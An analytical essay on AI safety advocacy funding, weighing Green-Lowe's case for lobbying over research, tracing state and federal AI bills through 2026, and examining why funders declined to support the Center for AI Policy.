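The larger problem is that the $1 trillion is the value of a law that Congress has already passed. The value of lobbying for it is

Δp × (B − C)

where B is the law's benefit, C is its cost, and Δp is the amount by which the lobbying raises the chance of passage. Green-Lowe gives no estimate of Δp. He argues only that it is positive, because a campaign with 30% more money can do more of everything that wins votes. Some campaigns fail through bad luck, as when the September 11 attacks pushed a patients' rights bill off the agenda in 2001, but he thinks supporting them was still a reasonable bet.

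With $1 trillion at stake, even a tiny Δp would justify a lobbyist's salary, and a similarly small improvement to the law would justify a researcher's. Suppose, for illustration, that the law has a 10% chance of passing. A lobbyist who raises that to 10.01% adds $100 million in expected value. A researcher who makes the law 0.1% better at preventing the disaster adds 10% × 0.1% × $1 trillion, which is also $100 million. Green-Lowe's estimate is a good reason to spend more on AI governance, but it doesn't show which of the two to hire. By the same arithmetic, a badly designed law that raised the chance of disaster by 0.1% would do $1 trillion of expected damage.

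### Whether early campaigns harden the opposition

The main example in this dispute is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of advanced models to file safety plans with the state attorney general and to be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed it. They predicted that regulating the development of models, rather than their harmful use, would hamper innovation, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported.

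In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht argued that the politics had changed for the worse, perhaps permanently. Before the bill, advocates could present safety rules as uncontroversial common sense. The fight united industry, open-source developers and skeptical academics in a coalition that would be ready to oppose any new bill, so "any future fight will be harder". Legislators elsewhere could reason that if even California had rejected a supposedly minimal bill, the case for it must be weak. Leicht said he was not condemning the decision to try. But by February 2025 he was advising against another such fight in California, because opponents could blame the safety movement for each unpopular state law.

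Green-Lowe answers that advocates had no better option. If they had warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, people would have doubted their sincerity, and if they had kept quiet, people would have asked why they hid the danger. He also thinks critics wrongly conclude that a bill creates opposition because the opposition appears after it. In his view, a later bill would have met the same opposition.

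A serious AI safety bill could not pass unnoticed either. By Green-Lowe's count, Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, or 299 in total. Most of them would have had jobs even without AI safety bills, because the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy. A bill takes months to get through committees and both chambers, and a public relations firm can prepare a campaign against it in a couple of weeks.

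A commenter on the EA Forum disputed the contrast between 299 corporate lobbyists and a few safety groups, saying that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The commenter added that outside lobbyists serve many clients, that firms often register people who do little lobbying, and that Amazon lobbyists had helped with the commenter's side projects for free. Green-Lowe replied that he was counting the people who could notice a bill, and that the chance of all 299 missing one for months was essentially zero. He agreed that total spending would be a better measure of influence. He didn't have the figures but was confident that the industry spent much more.

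The count shows that somebody would notice, but it doesn't address Leicht's concern about how well opponents organize. Lobbyists who work on copyright have no standing alliance with open-source developers against safety bills until a bill gives them a reason to form one.

Later events are better evidence. In *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of the veto, one participant feared that California might not try again and that no other state would copy the bill. Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on frontier AI. All three states' laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and an off switch.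 The 2024 veto didn't end the effort, but the bills that became law required less, which is roughly what Leicht's argument would predict.

It is hard to know how much of that retreat came from hardened opposition. Newsom had objected to the first bill's design, saying it could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. When he vetoed it, he also announced a new effort to develop guardrails, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. The experts he convened published their report in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on it. The failed campaign had created demand for policy research that then helped shape a law, which makes it harder to treat research as a stage that must end before advocacy begins, or to say, as Green-Lowe does, that the founding research is largely complete.

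Partisanship is a more specific risk. Green-Lowe thinks that roughly four hours of training per person will stop well-meaning progressives from comparing AI to global warming or COVID at work. He would also hire staff from both parties and endorse only bills with sponsors from both. When readers cited Joe Biden's executive order as a success that had turned Republicans against AI safety, he replied that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting for the Trump administration's position.

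Advocates who are trained to use better vocabulary still have the same public record. Leicht points out that an aide can learn in one search which side someone took on SB 1047, and that a clever new framing rarely works once people discover that the other party wanted the same thing last year. Even so, Republicans have since sponsored federal bills that require audits, so any association with Biden has not ruled out Republican support for them.

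### Learning to lobby

The third reason for delay is that people with political skill are scarce, as CAIP found when hiring. Computer scientists and philosophers could make poor use of their few introductions to senior politicians, so perhaps they should first build expertise and reputations through research.

Green-Lowe compares preparing for advocacy by doing research to training a pediatrician by having her write journal articles. He argues that advocates learn by pitching to politicians, organizing volunteers and finding out whether reporters will print their quotes. In his view, a good reputation as a researcher gets someone at most a warm introduction, which still takes months of follow-up. He doesn't object to practicing where less is at stake, on an uncontroversial bill or in state politics. If advocates must do research, he would have them research politicians, so that they know,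 for example, that Senator Chuck Grassley loves whistleblowers before they ask him to protect them.

He believes money can solve most of the shortage:

- **Longer grants.** Students and idealists will take a job that lasts six or twelve months. Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages often won't, so he wants multi-year commitments, and he would double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group.
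- **Headhunters.** CAIP grew slowly in 2024, partly because Green-Lowe screened candidates himself. A recruiter would do most of that work for about 20% of a new employee's salary.
- **Training.** He wants something like debate coaching, but less adversarial, in which people practice explaining their views aloud to audiences without a technical background. He also wants management courses for future directors.

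The commenter who questioned the lobbyist count agreed that advocacy could absorb more money, but was more comfortable with training people already committed to AI safety than with hiring mainstream lobbyists. CAIP's mixed staff suggests that an organization needs both kinds of people.

Some evidence suggests that beginners can do well at lobbying. The LessWrong post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* describes a campaigner with no political network who got about a third of the people he approached to take extinction risk seriously. ControlAI's early British briefings had the same success rate, and both figures may come from the same campaign.

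Green-Lowe says that almost anyone who can hold a civil conversation will do more good than harm. That is probably true of a first meeting, but less true of negotiations over a draft, where a polite advocate can still accept a bad clause.

### Ideas that nobody has drafted

In the fifth post, Green-Lowe lists eleven orphaned policies as evidence that the field already has more ideas than it can act on. Three of them show how much the missing work can vary, and what has happened since.

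**Compute monitoring** means tracking large clusters of AI chips so that the government knows who could be training a dangerous model. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* had worked out how often inspectors would need to visit, but not who they would be, who would pay for the hardware, or what penalties would apply. The idea had already reached Congress. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have location verification within six months of passage. Green-Lowe noted that it was still unclear how the verification would work. Even with that settled, the government could not learn what a chip is computing from its location.

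**Insurance requirements** would make frontier developers carry a minimum level of coverage, to give insurers a reason to check the developers' safety. CAIP never settled the minimum, and someone still had to decide the maximum deductible, which harms a policy could exclude, and who would pay if one claim bankrupted the insurer. This idea seems to have made the least progress of the three. AEI doesn't list insurance among the state laws' main subjects, and sponsors of the leading House bill don't mention it when describing the bill's main provisions.

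**Strict liability** would make a developer pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. Green-Lowe wanted a draft law ready for every state, along with lawsuits that would give judges the chance to adopt the rule themselves. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue under federal product liability law. A year later, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This standard is weaker because a company meets it by taking reasonable precautions.

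One commenter thought a backlog of undrafted ideas was healthy because each stage of a pipeline should discard some ideas, especially if a few policies do most of the good and others turn out to be harmful. The commenter quickly rated the ideas, skipping strict liability, and found three robustly good: compute monitoring, an antitrust waiver that would let companies negotiate safety standards, and an international crisis hotline. The commenter rated a fourth, a promise by AI companies to share windfall profits, as good but not urgent, and thought insurance might backfire because insured developers might take more risks.

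Green-Lowe replied that he did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to the field spending five or ten times as many hours proposing ideas as drafting them, since having an idea should be quick. He also knew of no organization whose job was to choose the best ideas and turn them into bills.

That is a fair answer, and even three good undrafted policies would be a backlog. But the catalog mostly shows a shortage of drafters, and drafting takes research. Setting an insurance minimum requires actuaries, and designing a chip that reports its location requires engineers. Green-Lowe therefore addresses much of the fifth post to researchers, telling them that a useful bill can be three pages long and that a charity's tax status lets it argue for a particular policy as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly. So the catalog supports changing what researchers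 work on more than replacing them with lobbyists.

### How long a law takes

Green-Lowe's last argument is about how long regulation takes. Congress needs at least six to nine months to pass even a bill with passionate support in both parties. An agency then has to hire staff and write rules, and companies get a few more months to comply. On this schedule, a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support would have led to working rules by about October 2027. Since that support didn't exist, he allowed three years to build it, which puts the rules in 2030.

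He compares these dates with forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. He also thinks the real deadline could come earlier, once AI companies are so important to the economy or the military that the government can no longer credibly threaten them.

This schedule makes lobbying urgent for someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, but it is almost an argument against the plan for someone who expects it in 2028, because rules that arrive in 2030 would be too late. That person might prefer the faster but more fragile tools that Green-Lowe ranks below an act of Congress. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect in January 2026, because it placed duties directly on developers instead of waiting for a new regulator to write rules.

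In Washington, a first attempt to stop the states failed in July 2025, when 99 senators voted to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits this largely to genuine popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Congress then moved toward binding rules sooner than Green-Lowe's account of its mood in 2025 would suggest. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three proposals came close to CAIP's old requests:

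- **The Great American AI Act.** In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group complained to Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
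- **The FRONTIER Act.** In July, Obernolte introduced a bill with five original cosponsors, Trahan among them. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- **The Senate draft.** Besides the duty of care, Stan reports, the negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

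CAIP had closed before any of these bills appeared, so they aren't evidence about its effectiveness, but they do support Green-Lowe's position on timing. An advocate who had spent 2025 getting to know committee staff could have influenced who does the audits and which state laws survive, while one who waited for better research would have arrived after others had written the first drafts. But nobody has shown that lobbying led to the bills. Congress was also reacting to AI-driven cyberattacks, and the field would have benefited from that attention even if it had waited.

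As of November 2026, none of this had produced the federal law Green-Lowe wanted. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. If Obernolte reintroduced the FRONTIER Act that month with overwhelming support, Green-Lowe's 29 months would run until June 2029.

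## What Green-Lowe concluded from the loss of funding

CAIP closed about a year before those bills appeared. Its ten staff cost about $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, nearly all of it in salaries and health insurance. The $150,000 Green-Lowe had left in May 2025 would have lasted roughly five weeks. CAIP had stopped operating by the time he published his last post in June, although he kept the corporation and website going in case he found more funding.

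In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee, but only about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, several smaller funders and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, all turned him down. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers mostly work for it part-time, had already said no in March 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an earlier supporter, probably wouldn't pay out its next grants until September or October.

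Green-Lowe argues that he did not plan badly, because a team of ten looked modest by the standards of 2024. He also saw no good way to shrink the team. Two lobbyists already covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and when he tried offering lower salaries, the candidates had "serious and obvious problems". But CAIP reached ten staff only in January 2025, had no guaranteed income, and was relying on donors to keep giving as freely as they had the year before.

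### The funders' reasons

Green-Lowe published the main rejection letters. The most detailed came from Open Philanthropy, which praised CAIP's policy ideas but said CAIP had not met an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, which have few donors because of political sensitivities and tax rules. It said several other advocacy groups were doing great work and also needed the money. Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was better than expected but still not good enough. It also said an ordinary charity could do the things CAIP did best, such as developing detailed policy.

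Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors had more promising options than they could fund. One SFF adviser admitted to relying mainly on "what DC people told me". Others credited rival groups with more policy change without naming the changes, and Macroscopic gave no reason.

The tax part of the high bar is easier to estimate than the political sensitivities. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). The deduction saves the donor $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. At the same cost, the donor could give only $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

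Green-Lowe objects that Open Philanthropy's letter contains no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, and he could connect at most three of them to the letter. He is right that nobody could have set a target from the letter. But it is more informative than he allows. It criticizes CAIP's skill at lobbying while praising the work of several other advocacy groups, which is at least a different complaint from thinking lobbying is a waste of money.

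Green-Lowe could reasonably question whether anyone at Open Philanthropy was qualified to judge political skill. By his account, it hired its first real governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP.

### Who judges the applications

In his sixth post, Green-Lowe argues that funders prefer research because most of their grantmakers have research backgrounds. He looked up the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a political position. He didn't count policy research, even at a Washington think tank.

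One person met this standard. Five were close calls, and he counted each as half an expert. Another ten had about a year's worth of internships and side projects, and he counted each as 15% of one. He classed fifteen people as mainly researchers, including a few recent graduates, and added half a researcher for each close call and for three of the ten with a little political experience:

Advocacy: 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

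Research: 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

That makes 3.8 researchers for every advocate, close to the ratio he found among the groups they fund. The ratio depends heavily on the five close calls, which included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. It would be 2.2 if all five were advocates and 8.6 if all five were researchers. Researchers are the majority either way, and only a much looser definition of advocacy would change that.

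Funders consult outsiders about politics, but Green-Lowe thinks many of these advisers are too junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who have seen Congress under only one balance of power. He wants political experts on staff, partly because a grantmaker can ignore an outside adviser without consequence but may find it awkward to overrule a manager. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its own approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people". *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, also describes a movement with a strong shared culture and close ties to its main donors, and cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture".

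None of this shows that grantmakers' backgrounds determine their grants. Donors who already believe in research would probably hire researchers to give their money away, and then the donors' beliefs would explain both the staff and the grants. Green-Lowe infers bias because he thinks his earlier posts ruled out every objective reason for preferring research, leaving only subjective ones. Anyone who found those posts less than conclusive has no reason to accept that inference.

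The timing is also a problem for his explanation. The funders' staff can't have changed much between 2024, when he could raise a salary in an hour, and 2025, when he couldn't raise one at all. A steady bias might keep advocacy underfunded for years, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop. The best evidence for his view is that SFF, which he rates above average for political expertise, was the only major funder that had backed CAIP, but that is a single case.

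### Scoring grants

Green-Lowe's second explanation, in the seventh post, is that the funders judge applications too informally. He could find nobody on their AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the Pacific states. Applicants there knew in advance how judges would score them. A rehousing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. For things that were hard to count, HomeBase described what it wanted in detail and averaged the ratings of independent judges. Then it published the scores. Federal law required this, but Green-Lowe says people from churches, hospitals and private foundations found it normal.

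Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to publish a grant rubric that includes some criteria different people would score alike, such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. Grantmakers could still overrule the total score if they wrote down why. A published rubric would make it harder to fund a project just because it appeals to the staff, and it would let outsiders argue about the criteria. For example, the foundation Ability Central gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. Green-Lowe would change those weights, which he knows about only because the foundation published them.

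The cost of work on rubrics would be small for the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance. If its overhead was about 12%, a typical figure for a foundation, 5% of that overhead would be $600,000, enough to pay at least two people to do this work full-time.

LTFF already scored applications numerically. A lead reviewer gave each one a score from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own, and the average had to pass a threshold, which rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. But the scores weren't based on written criteria, so applicants couldn't predict them, and a reviewer who undervalued advocacy would give it a lower score. Green-Lowe's examples from other foundations disprove one LTFF manager's claim to him that no functional fund in the world has formal criteria.

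Another grantmaker raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. If funders counted congressional meetings, advocates could book hundreds of pointless ones with minor staffers. Green-Lowe would also score the meetings' quality. When he inspected homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and big enough. He points out that restaurants know what food inspectors look for and mostly respond by washing the dishes. For a $1 million grant with a five-page rubric, he thinks cheating would usually take more effort than it was worth.

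This is a good reply to the worry about cheating. The harder problem is that even an honest count of meetings may be a poor guide to whether a law will pass. A shelter exists to give people a decent bed, while a meeting with a staffer is only a step toward passing a law, and no one knows how big a step. Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance gives funders very little feedback, because civilization either ends in a catastrophe or doesn't. That lack of feedback also makes it hard to choose the weights in a rubric.

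When a reader objected that funders could track advocacy in more detail than Green-Lowe had suggested, Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely. He proposed counting meetings, well-attended events, good press, endorsements quoted by congressional offices, and edits to bills. CAIP had reported numbers for all of these, but outsiders still can't tell what its 406 meetings achieved.

An LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", or millionths of a chance of catastrophe averted, per dollar, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe still thinks that a rough order of magnitude is better than none, though his own figures show how rough it would be. When valuing a law, he assumed that it had a 0.1% chance of averting a catastrophe, which is 1,000 micro-dooms. On that assumption, if a year of CAIP's work raised the law's chance of passing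 by one percentage point, it averted 10 micro-dooms at $160,000 each. If it raised the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, each micro-doom cost $16 million. Funders could use the estimate to see what they would have to disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

Green-Lowe adds that if funders can't estimate a grant's value even to within an order of magnitude, they should stop choosing among individual grants and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he thinks is advocacy. But a funder who can't estimate the value of one advocacy group can hardly rank advocacy as a whole above research.

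Vague funding decisions hurt researchers as well as advocates. Apart Research, which does technical safety research, complained that Open Philanthropy had reviewed its grants without much depth or feedback. Rubrics might be a good idea for everyone without changing how funding is split between research and advocacy.

### Other reasons donors may have said no

The simplest alternative explanation is that CAIP wasn't good enough. A former colleague who wrote reports for CAIP later concluded, after hearing from several people familiar with the funding world, that its own mistakes had mattered more than he first thought. They told him that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, though no one told him it had done more harm than good. Green-Lowe remembers the hiring as too slow. Both could be right, since a busy director screening candidates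 alone might be slow to fill jobs and still fill some of them badly. Two founding members also left early, partly because of disagreements over direction.

An LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 thought that political advocacy was unpromising in general and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. He repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. Another manager feared that CAIP would blur its message about extinction to gain influence. Green-Lowe sent three recent articles in which CAIP stated the danger plainly, but got no direct response.

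A refusal can also lead other donors to refuse. One EA Forum commenter was wary of rescuing a group that every major funder had passed over, because funders often know things they have little incentive to say in public. That caution is sensible for a small donor, but if the funders also rely on each other's decisions, several refusals may reflect only one or two independent judgments.

Informal funding decisions had also helped CAIP in 2024. A scored application with questions about management might have exposed some of CAIP's problems before donors paid for ten jobs. Green-Lowe himself writes that if he had known in 2023 exactly what donors expected, there is a good chance he would have turned the work down as impossible on the budget, which would have saved about $2 million.

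Two other theories come from readers of Green-Lowe's first post. One reader, who worked in government relations, pointed to press coverage that tied AI safety groups to their funders and made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The reader didn't know whether this had affected CAIP's donors. Green-Lowe says coverage had become much friendlier by 2025, which makes it a less likely reason for a drop in funding that year, though donors may still have remembered the earlier coverage.

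The other reader suggested that funders who have invested in AI companies, or are close to people who have, may avoid groups that would slow those companies down. He wasn't confident that this explained CAIP's troubles, and he cited Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had given money to CAIP, as a counterexample.

### What the funders have changed

Green-Lowe wanted the large funders to keep hiring until they had at least ten new political advocates and ten new grantmakers from mainstream philanthropy, and to publish their criteria. He asked readers with friends at these funders to press them about it, at parties if necessary. He also suggested that medium-sized donors hire their own analyst, for perhaps three months and $50,000. He thought this could start to make sense for a donor with as little as $100,000 to give, if a well-chosen advocacy grant did twice as much good as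 a research grant. At that size the donor would only break even, because the $50,000 left after paying the analyst would do as much good as $100,000 of research grants. The case is stronger if a few donors share the analyst, as he also proposed.

A grantmaker replied on LessWrong that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that many will do it ten hours a week, but vetting them takes as long as vetting a full-time employee. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also describes a poor supply of candidates and says it is hard to get hired without knowing AI safety. Green-Lowe asked why funders couldn't hire full-time staff from ordinary foundations to review budgets and performance, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers.

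Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has since moved some way toward Green-Lowe's position on hiring. In October 2025 it advertised for one or two policy advisers in *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*. The job involved advocacy, was expressly not a research position, and called for a record of changing federal policy. For a later job funding communications work, Coefficient Giving expected many of its best candidates to come from communications, advocacy or campaigns. The person it hired in June 2026 was very nearly the kind of hire Green-Lowe had asked for. According to Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright*, the new hire had made grants at a climate foundation and spent over a decade building campaigns.

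The most senior appointment fits his advice less well. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank, began leading US AI policy grants. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) credits the institute with real policy influence, but Watney's earlier jobs were also in policy research, so Green-Lowe might have scored him as a borderline case. Watney says philanthropy should make sure there are "well-vetted ideas on the shelf", whereas Green-Lowe had complained that there were already enough of them. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* does list coalition-building among the skills Watney's new team wants.

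In its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview Philanthropy accepts experience in Congress, campaigns or advocacy groups, but also at think tanks and AI companies. Longview says the person leading its US policy grants came from research.

There is less sign of formal scoring. Coefficient Giving still asks its grantmakers for "holistic" judgment, and it has been trying to make decisions faster. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. This may work well, but it gives outsiders even less idea of how to qualify. Longview is closer to what Green-Lowe wanted. In its advertisement, it tells grantmakers to estimate cost-effectiveness when they decline a grant as well as when they approve one. Green-Lowe had been unable to find out whether this was done.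 Longview doesn't promise to show applicants the estimates.

It is hard to say how much more money now reaches advocates. Coefficient Giving's AI governance team gave out over $140 million in 2025 for work that included both research and advocacy, according to an advertisement reposted by Jobera. Longview Philanthropy named US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas it supported that year, and it aims to move $200 million in 2026, according to its *People Operations Associate*.

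*Stop donating to AI safety research* found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025. A commenter pointed out several large policy grants missing from the count, but the author believed they all went to 501(c)(3)s. The author found one notable grant to a 501(c)(4), $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Green-Lowe's former colleague estimated that direct advocacy made up about 2.5% of all AI safety spending in 2025, with a range of 1% to 15%. The range is wide partly because funders don't publish every grant, and political grants may be the most likely to stay private.

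Coefficient Giving says the main obstacle is now a lack of good applicants. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists advocacy in neglected countries among the work for which funders rarely see promising proposals. In *The Flood*, Leicht says Washington has a similar shortage, with only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations. He expects newly rich AI company employees to have money to spend on politics within a year. They could give the existing groups more than those groups can use well and provoke a backlash, or they could wait until there are more groups to choose from.
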